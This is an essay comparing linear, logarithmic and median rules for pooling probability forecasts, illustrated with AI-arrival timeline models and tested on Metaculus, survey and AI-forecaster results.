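Mennen considers external Bayesianity a defect in a rule that treats forecasters equally. If two forecasters gave different probabilities to something that then happened, the one who gave it the higher probability has earned more trust. A rule that keeps their weights equal does not reflect this. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the linear pool when one model is roughly right but nobody knows which, and the revised weights apply Bayes' rule to that case.

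Suppose one forecast puts the arrival rate at a constant 10% a year, another puts it at a constant 1%, and the two have equal weights. The linear pool and the logarithmic pool of the two densities both start at 5.5% a year. After 20 years without arrival, the faster forecast's weight in the linear pool has fallen from 50% to 14%, and the pooled rate has fallen to 2.3% a year. The logarithmic pool stays at 5.5% a year however long the wait, even though the slower forecast made a long wait more likely.

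An analyst could revise the weights in the density pool too. Using 41%, 19% and 39% for the three AI forecasts after 2030 would lower its figure for 2050 from 54.2% to 51.3%. But this would give a different result from conditioning the original pool, so the rule would no longer be externally Bayesian. Mennen argues that the density pool updates correctly only if its user ignores what the evidence implies about the forecasters.

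Sevilla defended external Bayesianity in an exchange with Mennen. He agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but doubted that pooling their probabilities provides such evidence. Mennen answered that the evidence comes from the event everyone is updating on, not from the pooling. Mennen seems right about arrival dates, because 2030 passing without arrival is direct evidence about a model that gave that outcome only a 43% chance. Sevilla considers external Bayesianity a weaker argument than measured accuracy, but a better one than the other theoretical properties he has seen.

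Dietrich and List defend the property on practical grounds, arguing that a rule without it invites manipulation. With a linear pool, someone who wanted a high figure for 2050 would reveal before pooling that 2030 had passed without arrival, whereas with an odds pool they would reveal it afterwards.

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, goes further and calls the failure to follow Bayes' rule "a death penalty for the averaging rule". The argument assumes that a group's beliefs at any time depend only on its members' beliefs at that time. A linear pool with revised weights breaks that assumption, because it needs a record of the probability each forecast originally gave to no arrival before 2030. Once biological anchors and the Direct Approach have been conditioned on no arrival, their new distributions don't show that one gave this outcome 92% and the other 43%. For published models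 the record exists, so there is little reason to forbid its use, but a committee that has only its members' current opinions may not have one.

Another defence of logarithmic pooling comes from supra-Bayesianism, which treats other people's stated probabilities as evidence to update on. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) consider people who start from the same distribution, each learn privately that some outcomes are impossible, and then announce their full updated distributions. Only logarithmic pooling of the densities always gives the supra-Bayesian answer in this setting. Linear pooling gives it only when everyone has learned the same thing.

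Suppose one person holds the original biological anchors forecast and another holds the same forecast conditioned on no arrival by 2030. The density pool gives zero probability to the years up to 2030 and keeps the later periods in their original proportions, so it gives 42.4% to 2031–2050, the same as the better-informed person. This result holds for any nonzero weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, the linear pool still gives 4% to years that have already passed.

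This result is of little use for the three AI models, which do not share a starting distribution. If they shared one and differed only in which periods they had ruled out, all three would give identical figures, because none of them rules out any of the four periods. Supra-Bayesianism does not support external Bayesianity in general either. Dietrich points out that supra-Bayesian beliefs need not follow Bayes' rule when the group learns something new, which is a reason to doubt that they count as Bayesian group beliefs. An outside observer who reasons correctly about forecasters may well come to trust some of them more as evidence arrives, as Mennen recommends.

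### Pooling a 2020 forecast with a 2023 forecast in 2026

An analyst combining biological anchors with the two 2023 models at the end of 2026 should first condition all three on no arrival by then. The odds pool requires conditioning before pooling. With the density pool, conditioning before or after pooling gives the same result, as long as the periods stay the same and one of them ends in 2026.

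With the linear pool, whether to revise the weights depends on when the analyst chose them. An analyst who weights the models by plausibility in late 2026 already knows that the technology has not arrived, and should apply those weights to the conditioned forecasts without revising them. Weights chosen in 2023 need revising, but only for the years since. The 2023 modellers knew that the technology had not arrived in 2020, 2021 or 2022, so their models should gain no weight for predicting that.

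The revision for survival is small so far. The Direct Approach gave 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2029, which suggests about 20% by 2026. If the other two models gave about 3% each, equal weights from 2023 become 29% for the Direct Approach and 35% for each of the others. Other evidence, such as the unexpectedly fast growth of effective compute, could easily outweigh this. If that growth were twice as probable under the Direct Approach as under the other two, its weight would rise from 29% to 45%, so revising for survival alone would move the weights in the wrong direction.

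Conditioning a forecast on AI not having arrived yet can only move its distribution later. If biological anchors gave 3% to the years through 2026, conditioning moves its median from 2052 to about 2055, although the growth in compute since 2020 points to an earlier date. Dietrich and List's case for external Bayesianity applies when forecasters have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. A 2020 forecast and a 2023 forecast rest on different information, and removing the past years from the older one does not add the other news since 2020. If the model is public, it is better to rerun it with current growth rates and a 2026 starting date, and to condition the old forecast only when that is impossible.

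## Choosing a rule for models and for people

The usual argument for choosing between the linear pool and the odds pool depends on where the forecasts come from. A model gives the probability of arrival if its assumptions are true. When exactly one of several sets of assumptions is true, the law of total probability gives the overall probability:

P(TAI by t) = P(A₁) × P(TAI by t | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(TAI by t | Aₙ)

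Here Aᵢ means that model i's assumptions are true. The formula is a linear pool in which each model's weight is the credence, or probability, that someone gives to its assumptions. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI gave this as its reason for pooling models linearly.

Someone who is certain that either biological anchors or the Direct Approach is right, and considers them equally likely, has to use the linear pool. Their probability of arrival by 2030 is half of 8% plus half of 57%, or 32.5%. The odds pool gives 25.3%, which contradicts their credences.

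The same argument leads to a different rule for people, because a person's considered view does not depend on one set of assumptions. A forecaster who gives 15% for 2030 has already allowed for the chance that various models are wrong. Another who gives 28% may know different things, and both can be calibrated, so the task is to combine what they know rather than decide which of them is right. The argument therefore supports averaging log-odds, because independent evidence adds up on that scale.

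The case for using the odds pool on people is weaker than the case for the rule used on models. It explains why drawing one forecaster at random describes the problem poorly, but it doesn't derive the odds pool from anything, and the odds pool averages forecasters' separate evidence instead of adding it up. Epoch AI says it uses the odds pool on people because doing so follows forecasting best practice, which is an appeal to the pool's record on resolved questions.

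### Do the compute models fit the argument?

The three compute models' assumptions are not mutually exclusive, because Davidson extended Cotra's framework. Cotra's fixed trends are better read as a simplification than as a claim that AI won't speed up research. Someone who accepts both the brain-based requirement and the speed-up could drop Cotra's biological anchors model, because Davidson's model already includes both. Equal weights on Davidson and the Direct Approach give probabilities of 35% by 2030, 71.5% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, compared with 26%, 63% and 86% for all three models.

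One fix is to assign credences to the assumptions instead of the models. The table sorts the models by two of their assumptions and shows the probability of arrival by 2030.

| | Progress follows past trends | AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement based on the brain | Biological anchors, 8% | Davidson, 13% |
| Requirement based on imitating text | Direct Approach, 57% | None of the three |

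Suppose someone gives each row and each column 50% and treats the two questions as independent. Each cell then gets 25% of the credence. If help from AI cannot delay arrival, the empty cell's arrival probability is at least 57%, and the overall probability is at least 34%. Weighting the three models equally gives only 26%, because the brain-based requirement gets two thirds of the credence just for appearing in two models. The grid is still too coarse, since the models also disagree about growth rates, but its cells are at least mutually exclusive.

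The three models are not exhaustive either. The AI Futures Project lists other ways to forecast AGI, including trends in benchmark results and in revenue. In December 2025, its simplest revenue extrapolation had AI companies earning $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Someone might reasonably put 20% on all three compute models being wrong. If q is the probability of arrival by 2030 in that case, the total is:

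0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × q

This ranges from 20.8% to 40.8%, depending on q. Epoch AI scaled its staff's weights to sum to 1, which treats the leftover case like the average of the listed models. That would probably have been a mistake for the three compute models, because effective compute grew unexpectedly fast, which points to earlier dates.

The linear pool and the odds pool both count shared assumptions twice and leave out models nobody built, so neither failure is a reason to prefer the odds pool. The linear pool is still the natural rule for combining rival assumptions. But its weights are credences only if someone has worked out which assumptions compete, and giving three published models equal weight is a poor substitute for that work.

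### The argument in practice: Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's review is the clearest application of the argument. Epoch AI divided ten forecasts into five models, which it called roughly "prior-forming", and five judgement-based forecasts, which it called "posterior-forming". It fitted a gamma curve to each forecast, then combined the models' curves with a linear pool and the judgement-based curves with an odds pool.

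| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insight-based model | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |

Semi-informative priors, another model by Davidson, estimates how likely AI would seem to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into it so far without success. The phase transitions model is based on how often economies have shifted to a much faster mode of growth. The insight-based model extrapolates the rate of major discoveries. The last model forecasts when a computer could run a detailed copy of a human brain.

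Semi-informative priors deliberately leaves out most of the information biological anchors uses, so its 11% for 2050 can be a sensible answer for someone with little information even if biological anchors is right. The models are therefore not simply rival sets of assumptions, but the linear pool still makes sense if its weights reflect how likely the extra information is to be reliable. A weather forecaster whose radar may be broken can put some weight on the radar's forecast and the rest on the usual frequency of rain. In the same way, semi-informative priors can be the fallback for anyone who thinks brain comparisons may be uninformative.

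Whole brain emulation does not fit even that reading, because it is another route to the same event. If the routes were independent and each model were right about its own route, the probability that at least one would succeed by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Averaging 47% and 25% gives 36%, which is lower than the probability for one route alone, although adding a route cannot make arrival less likely. Epoch AI notes that the routes are not independent, partly because AI that arrived first would reduce the incentive to emulate brains. Whole brain emulation has a weight of only 3%, so the error hardly matters here.

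The published results can be compared with pools calculated directly from the rounded figures in the review's table:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool, published | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Models, linear pool, from the table | 6.3% | 28.9% | 51.1% | About 2098 |
| Models, odds pool, from the table | 5.8% | 24.2% | 51.0% | About 2098 |
| Judgements, odds pool, published | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

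The published linear pool differs from the one calculated from the table because Epoch AI pooled the fitted curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally misses at least one of three published points. Comparing the published 8% for 2030 with the odds pool's 5.8% would exaggerate the effect of the pooling rule, because most of that gap comes from curve fitting. The entire gap for 2100 also comes from curve fitting.

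The table does not support Epoch AI's remark that the aggregation method matters even more than the weights when the choice is between the linear pool and the odds pool. Switching between these rules changes the 2050 figure by 4.7 percentage points and the other two by half a point or less. The two rules give similar figures for 2100 because the biological anchors probability is well above 50% and those of the slower models are well below it, so their effects nearly cancel on the log-odds scale.

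Changing the weights has a much larger effect than changing the pooling rule. The review lists the weights that each of eight employees chose. One gave biological anchors 83%, which produces a linear-pool probability of 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100. Another gave them 14%, which produces 16% and 33%. The median arrival date is about 2066 with the first employee's weights and well after 2100 with the second's. With any of the eight employees' weights, switching to the odds pool moves the 2050 figure by at most about 5 points.

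The rule matters more for very late dates. If biological anchors has reached 99%, whole brain emulation 99.9% and the three slow models 30%, the linear pool gives 67% and the odds pool 89%. For the linear pool to reach 90%, the slow models, which have 47% of the weight, must reach about 79%. The published linear pool reaches 90% in 3022. A gamma curve close to the biological anchors figures reaches 99% around 2200 or a few decades later, so the odds pool would reach 90% some eight centuries earlier. The weights matter too. With those of the employee who favoured biological anchors most, the linear pool would reach 90% once the slow models reached only 38%.

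Epoch AI's remark is easier to defend if "aggregation method" includes averaging dates, because the slow models' medians are so late that the weighted average of all five medians is 2101 or later, possibly centuries later.

Epoch AI added that the pooling method mattered less for the judgement-based forecasts, and the two pools of those forecasts differ noticeably only for 2100. Curve fitting can matter just as much. Epoch AI fitted Holden Karnofsky's curve to his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036, which was more than 10%. The fitted curve gave a probability of 24% by 2030. Replacing that 24% with 8% would lower the odds pool for 2030 from 24% to 21%, even though Karnofsky's weight was only 12%.

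The 44-year gap between the two pooled medians therefore arises mostly because the people gave much higher probabilities than the slow models, which hold nearly half of the models' weight. Epoch AI's choice of different rules has little effect on the gap.

### People who answer 0% or 100%

The odds pool's veto causes problems in practice when people answer 0% or 100%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's points and taken the arithmetic mean of the curves, which is an equal-weight linear pool.

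Adamczewski could not use the odds pool on these curves because, in nearly every year, many of them were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, which made the pooled probability 0 or 1 as well. A computer can store 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so a very confident "yes" could override an equally confident "no". More precise arithmetic would not have been enough, because many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves. At least half of respondents gave zero when asked for the probability of full automation of occupations within ten years.

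Averaging dates also failed. The median respondent said full automation of occupations would take 70 years to reach a 50% chance, but the mean answer was 784,000 years.

The usual fix is to clip the forecasts at some floor and a matching ceiling. Adamczewski tried several levels and found that the arithmetic mean of the survey's curves roughly matched an odds pool with forecasts clipped at 10% and 90%. A simple example shows why. Suppose half of the respondents give 0% and half give 60%:

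| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30% |
| Odds pool, floor of 10% | 29% |
| Odds pool, floor of 1% | 11% |
| Odds pool, floor of 0.1% | 3.7% |

Answers of 0%, 0.1% and 1% have nearly the same effect on the linear pool, while the odds pool's result depends almost entirely on the floor. Adamczewski considers clipping at 10% extreme, since the survey asked for the dates at which respondents' probabilities reached 10% and 90%. He rejects clipped odds pooling as a headline method because the choice of floor is so subjective.

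The match at 10% holds for this survey but not for the compute models. Raising the biological anchors forecast for 2030 from 8% to 10% gives an odds pool of 21.9%, still well below the linear pool's 26%. The odds pool would reach 26% only if the biological anchors and Davidson forecasts both rose to about 15%.

Adamczewski instead used the median of the respondents' probabilities, though he had very low confidence that this was an improvement on the mean. Conveniently, the median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over dates. Adamczewski did not have a proof, but there is a short one for an odd number of forecasts. The median probability for 2050 is at least 40% exactly when more than half of the forecasts reach 40% by 2050, which is also exactly when the median of their 40% dates is no later than 2050.

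The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it is more concentrated. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones, which pulled up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, near 0 and near 1. A majority was almost certain that automation would happen by 2500, and a minority of sceptics pulled down the mean.

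The median doesn't depend on how far away the other forecasts are. For the three compute models, it is Davidson's forecast, which is in the middle in 2030, 2050 and 2100. The result would be the same whether the Direct Approach gave 57% or 99% by 2030. That may be acceptable with hundreds of respondents, but with three models it discards most of the information.

Adamczewski's final curve differs from the earlier ones in more than the aggregation rule:

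| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last curve merges the task and occupation questions with equal weight and uses flexible curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points. The flexible curves made little difference. Merging accounts for an unknown part of the change in the 50% date, since the mean of the two earlier curves would also reach 50% between 2047 and 2110. But that mean could not reach 80% before 2110, so the median rule probably accounts for at least seven years of the change that brought the 80% date forward to 2103.

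Poor fits could distort an odds pool more than a linear pool. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. That error changes the respondent's contribution to a linear pool by about 10 percentage points, but in an odds pool it has about three times the effect of changing their answer from 90% to 50%.

The survey also casts doubt on whether people hold considered views. Among respondents who gave dates, the median answer for a 50% chance that machines could do every task was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median reached 50% only at 40 years. If the wording of a question can double the predicted wait, an answer of 0% is weak evidence that the respondent knows something others don't. The odds pool seems better suited to a small team of practised forecasters than to a survey like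 this one.

### Matching the pool to a scoring rule

One can also choose a pooling rule by which kind of error matters most, regardless of the source of the forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden connect each pooling rule to a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the probability they gave and what happened.

Their construction uses the difference between the reward if an event happens and the reward if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gives the event a 70% chance earns 0.82 if it happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.8. For any probability p, the difference is 4p − 2. Under the logarithmic rule it is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds. To pool several forecasts, they average these differences and find the probability whose difference equals that average. Because 4p − 2 is linear in p, the quadratic rule leads to the average probability,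 which is the linear pool. The logarithmic rule leads to the average log-odds.

Suppose two experts give 10% and 50%. The linear pool is 30% and the odds pool is 25%. The table compares the penalty for each pool, under its matching rule, with the average penalty for trusting one expert at random.

| Penalty | Random expert | Matching pool | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, event happens | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
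| Squared error, event doesn't happen | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 1.50 | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

As with the three AI forecasts, the improvement is the same whatever happens, and moving away from the matching pool lowers the guaranteed improvement. For example, raising the linear pool's 30% to 35% increases the improvement in squared error to 0.11 if the event happens but cuts it to less than 0.01 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden also describe a contractor who earns a score for a forecast and pays each expert a share of what that expert's own forecast would have earned. The matching pool gives the contractor the largest guaranteed profit.

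Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about how much differences between small probabilities matter. It seems natural to choose a pooling rule by the same judgement. An insurer pricing a rare disaster would have reason to use the odds pool, and someone who only needs to know whether arrival by 2050 is likely could use the linear pool.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed a similar rule of thumb of averaging on the scale that suits the purpose, with probabilities for bets and log-odds for forecasting. Mennen replied that the probability to use for betting is also the best one to report under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reporting. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% does best by reporting 30% under any proper rule, including the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

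Mennen replies that if the evidence supports a particular combined probability, the scoring rule gives no reason to report a different one. The guarantee is useful to someone who has no view on how the experts' errors are related and wants protection against the worst case. But it compares the pool only with a randomly chosen expert, which is a low standard. It does not imply that a pool will have the best average score under its matching rule.

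### The expected-value objection

The objection that benefits scale with probability, not log-odds, is clearest in a choice between two options. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%, like the outsider and the insider in the earlier example. The linear pool gives 5.05%, so the gamble's expected value is about 25 and it is the better choice. The safe option is better under the odds pool, which gives 1.04% and an expected value of about 5 for the gamble.

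The difference grows as the sceptical expert becomes more extreme. If the sceptic's probability is one in a billion, the linear pool is still 5%, but the odds pool falls to about one in 95,000. The prize would then have to be about 950,000 for the gamble to match the safe option. If the sceptic gives a probability of exactly zero, no prize is large enough, even though the other expert still thinks the gamble has a 10% chance. Such extreme probabilities often come from a calculation, and the chance of a mistake in it may be far higher than one in a billion.

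The three compute models can produce the same reversal. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 million and saves $4.4 million if transformative AI arrives by 2030. It is worth funding if the probability of arrival is above 22.7%. The programme is therefore worth funding under the linear pool, which gives 26% and an expected saving of $1.14 million, but not under the odds pool, which gives 20.5% and $0.90 million. The expected savings under biological anchors, Davidson and the Direct Approach are $0.35 million, $0.57 million and $2.51 million, and their average equals the linear pool's $1.14 million.

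This agreement holds for any payoff. If one model is right and the weights are credences, the expected value of a decision is the weighted average of its expected values under each model. A linear pool of the full distributions gives this average.

Pooling only one number from each forecast can give the wrong answer, even with a linear pool. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and its value depends on how long it lasts. Its expected lifetime is 10 years under the first forecast and 1,000 under the second, an average of 505 years. Averaging the annual probabilities gives 5.05%, which implies a lifetime of 19.8 years. The odds pool gives 1.04%, which implies 96 years, closer but still wrong. The average annual probability applies only to the first year, because each year of survival shifts weight to the more optimistic expert. A planner should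 therefore pool whole arrival-date distributions, or calculate the value under each forecast and average the results.

The objection depends more on the argument from exclusive assumptions than it appears to. The averages of $1.14 million and 505 years are correct if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. If both experts in the gamble are calibrated and the one who says 0.1% has all of the other's information and more, the right probability is 0.1% and the gamble is a bad choice. Expected value depends directly on probability, but that doesn't determine how to estimate it. The objection is strong for models with conflicting assumptions, but for people with different information it mainly shows how harmful it is to trust an extreme forecast that turns out to be careless.

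### How forecasting teams pool now

Recent practice broadly follows the division between models and people, although people's forecasts are not always combined with the odds pool. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI that programs so well that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another the speed-up that AI gives engineers, and a third AI companies' revenue. The team ran each method separately and combined the results in a weighted mixture, which is a linear pool. Each author chose their own weights, and the speed-up method received the most weight.

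The methods are different ways to estimate one quantity, and they share a model of how effective compute grows, so they are not mutually exclusive hypotheses. They also gave similar dates, but a linear pool does not become narrower when its components agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, thought the agreement was some reason for more confidence and made his final forecast slightly narrower than the pool, which is a small, informal version of extremizing. The case for doing this is limited because the same person had guessed the inputs to all three methods. The team acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when choosing those inputs.

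Brendan Halstead moved his forecast in the opposite direction. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. This cuts the log-odds by about half for 2030 and by more than a third for 2035. Eli Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

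Medians are commonly used to combine forecasts from panels of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A median can handle probabilities of zero, which made the odds pool fail in Adamczewski's analysis.

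The AI Futures Project uses the pool as a starting point for judgement, and those judgements can change the forecast more than the choice of pooling rule does. Halstead's adjustment of about 10 percentage points is nearly twice the 5.5-point gap between the linear pool and the odds pool for the three compute models in 2030.

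## How the rules have scored on resolved questions

Epoch AI followed forecasting best practice in using the odds pool on people's forecasts. That practice is based partly on tests against questions with known answers. These tests mostly use the Brier score, which is the average squared error, and log loss, which is the average logarithmic penalty. Lower is better on both. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

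### Geopolitics, trivia and football

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a single factor, which amounts to extremizing from an even-odds baseline. It beat several widely used rules, including, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, the mean, the median and a beta-transformed linear pool on the Brier score. The beta-transformed pool can also push forecasts towards 0 or 1, so the comparison was not only with rules that don't extremize.

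The right factor is much less certain. The values that gave the best Brier score ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. A factor of 1.16 changes a pooled forecast of 70% to 73%, while a factor of 3.92 changes it to 97%.

*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reports an older experiment that found no clear winner. Ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answered trivia questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that each choice was right. On a quadratic score, where higher is better, the linear pool of their probabilities scored 0.562 and the odds pool 0.570. After the groups discussed the questions, the linear pool did better, scoring 0.577 to the odds pool's 0.557.

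Seaver also multiplied the four people's odds together, which treats their evidence as independent and extremizes the odds pool by a factor of four. This scored 0.495, slightly worse than the 0.5 from always saying 50%.

Sevilla attributes the tie between the two averages to the range of the answers, which he gives as 5% to 95%. He simulated 100,000 sets of ten forecasts to see how much the rules usually differ. When most of the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, the pools typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points. When the range widened to 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference could reach 18 points. Questions with moderate forecasts therefore provide little evidence about which rule is better.

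The plain average can beat the odds pool. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, studied a contest in which thousands of people gave probabilities for American football games. The plain average of the probabilities beat their geometric mean and every power mean of the odds, including the odds pool. The average player had a badly negative score, and only 6 of 2,231 players beat the crowd. The players were probably overconfident, in which case a rule that gives more extreme answers would make the forecasts worse. Reeves and Pennock found some evidence that averaging odds works better for anyone who can identify the best players in advance.

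Mennen makes a similar point about the tests that favour log-odds. The forecasters in those tests were underconfident, so any rule that gave more extreme answers would have done well. He predicted that the advantage would disappear if both pools were extremized by the best amount.

### Metaculus questions

Two analyses of resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus let us check that prediction. The first covers 847 questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. It scores each rule twice, once with all forecasters weighted equally and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

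| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Odds pool, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Linear pool, recent forecasts count more | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Odds pool, recent forecasts count more | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The odds pool scores better than the linear pool in both comparisons, but the weights matter more than the rule. Switching from the linear pool to the odds pool improves the Brier score by 0.006 to 0.008, while giving more weight to recent forecasts improves it by 0.014 to 0.016. The log losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the actual outcome of 69% with the weighted odds pool and 68% with the weighted linear pool.

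The geometric mean of the plain probabilities, without rescaling, did slightly better than either method, scoring 0.114 and 0.368 with the same weights. It has no good theoretical justification, since its probabilities for "yes" and "no" sum to less than 100%. It did better because it lowers the probability of "yes", which happened to offset Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate how often interesting events would happen.

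Sevilla then compared more rules on 899 questions, reusing the first analysis's code. All of the following results give more weight to recent forecasts:

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, best factor in hindsight (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Odds pool, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Odds pool, Neyman and Roughgarden factor, 50% baseline | 0.111 | 0.351 |
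| Odds pool, Neyman and Roughgarden factor, 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Mennen's prediction was mostly right. Without extremizing, the odds pool's log loss is 0.022 lower than the linear pool's. When both are extremized by their best factors, the gap shrinks to 0.005 and the Brier scores are almost equal. Most of the odds pool's advantage on these questions therefore comes from its more extreme forecasts, which the linear pool can match by extremizing.

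### Choosing the factor after the fact

The best factors in that table come from the same questions they were scored on. The analyst behind the first comparison objected that this proves little, because some factor will always improve a set of past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a factor that corrects the older forecasts could make the newer ones worse.

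Sevilla replied that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions had about a 70% chance of beating the plain odds pool over the next 100. When the other analyst tested that method on past questions, it did only marginally better than the median and the plain odds pool over about the last 200. The analyst thought this improvement was too small to support the 70% figure. Guessing the factor badly can also worsen the log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A factor of 2.5 raised it from 0.371 to 0.387 but left the Brier score almost unchanged.

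The same concern applies to the geopolitical test, whose factor also came from the data at hand. Satopää and colleagues themselves warn in their 2015 paper on information diversity that such methods are prone to overfitting, meaning that they pick up chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor avoids most of this problem because it depends only on the number of forecasters. With a 50% baseline, it did as well as the best factor chosen in hindsight. The 36% baseline, however, is the share of these same 899 questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. Sevilla acknowledges this, but argues that forecasters could have estimated the share from earlier questions because it was fairly stable over time.

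The gain from the 36% baseline is also hard to explain. Moving the baseline from 50% to 36% raises every extremized probability. With 78 forecasters and a pooled forecast of 20%, for example, the extremized forecast rises from 8% to 12%. If users already overestimated the chance of "yes", this should have made the forecasts less accurate. Until someone repeats the result on new questions, 0.351 is a better guide than 0.340 to what this factor can achieve.

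### Tests with AI forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which makes larger tests possible. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs the same AI forecaster ten times on each question and combines the answers. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions and scores them as the questions resolve, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138.

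Its designers then extremized by √3, the limit of Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for large groups, to avoid fitting a factor to the benchmark. The extremized odds pool scored 0.1085. The linear pool, extremized by multiplying the log-odds of the mean by the same factor, scored 0.1076. This is better evidence for extremizing than the Metaculus results, because the factor was not tuned to these questions. It also supports Mennen again, since the extremized linear pool did at least as well as the extremized odds pool.

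A simple explanation for the improvement is that the system hedges, giving probabilities too close to 50%. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, where a hedging forecaster has the most to gain. In Neyman and Roughgarden's theory, the factor makes up for evidence that different forecasters hold separately. That probably isn't the reason here, because ten runs of one system share the same training and search many of the same sources. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI and 1.72 for human superforecasters, so even on the same benchmark the best factor depends on who is forecasting.

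In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an AI rated how well each new batch of search results fitted "yes" and "no", and a formula added the resulting evidence to the log-odds, even though the evidence overlapped. Across several versions, the best results on 80 questions came from counting each batch at between 0% and 35% of its stated strength. The experimenters chose those percentages on the same questions, so the exact values are unreliable, but full strength was clearly too much.

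Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of the two pools in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They arranged 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker members of a group could together match its strongest member, for a total of 1,121 pairs. The members of each group had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. They fitted the weights on half of those questions and tested them on the other half.

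| | Pairs that match or beat the strongest member | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| Odds pool, fitted weights | 7.5% | 41.7% |

The linear and logarithmic pools score about the same with equal weights, but the linear pool scores far better with fitted weights. Some of that lead may come from letting the weights sum to something other than 1, rather than from the pooling itself. This lets the linear pool lower every probability, which helps if the forecasters say "yes" too often. The logarithmic pool can't do this, because scaling the log-odds only moves probabilities towards or away from 50%.

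Peng and colleagues also describe other 2026 work. Aitchison and colleagues found that the forecasts of the strongest AI models can be highly correlated, so somewhat weaker but more varied models add more to a pool. Douven compared rules on forecasts from fifteen language models and found that methods trained on past questions beat all the classical pools. Both results favour learning how forecasters relate to one another over looking for a better averaging formula. Without past questions to learn from, the plain average remains a strong default, and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls the equal-weight linear pool hard to beat in practice.

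### Tests on whole distributions

All of these questions have yes-or-no answers, for which the odds pool and the density pool are the same rule. Comparing the two pools requires a test on whole distributions, which is the form arrival-date forecasts take.

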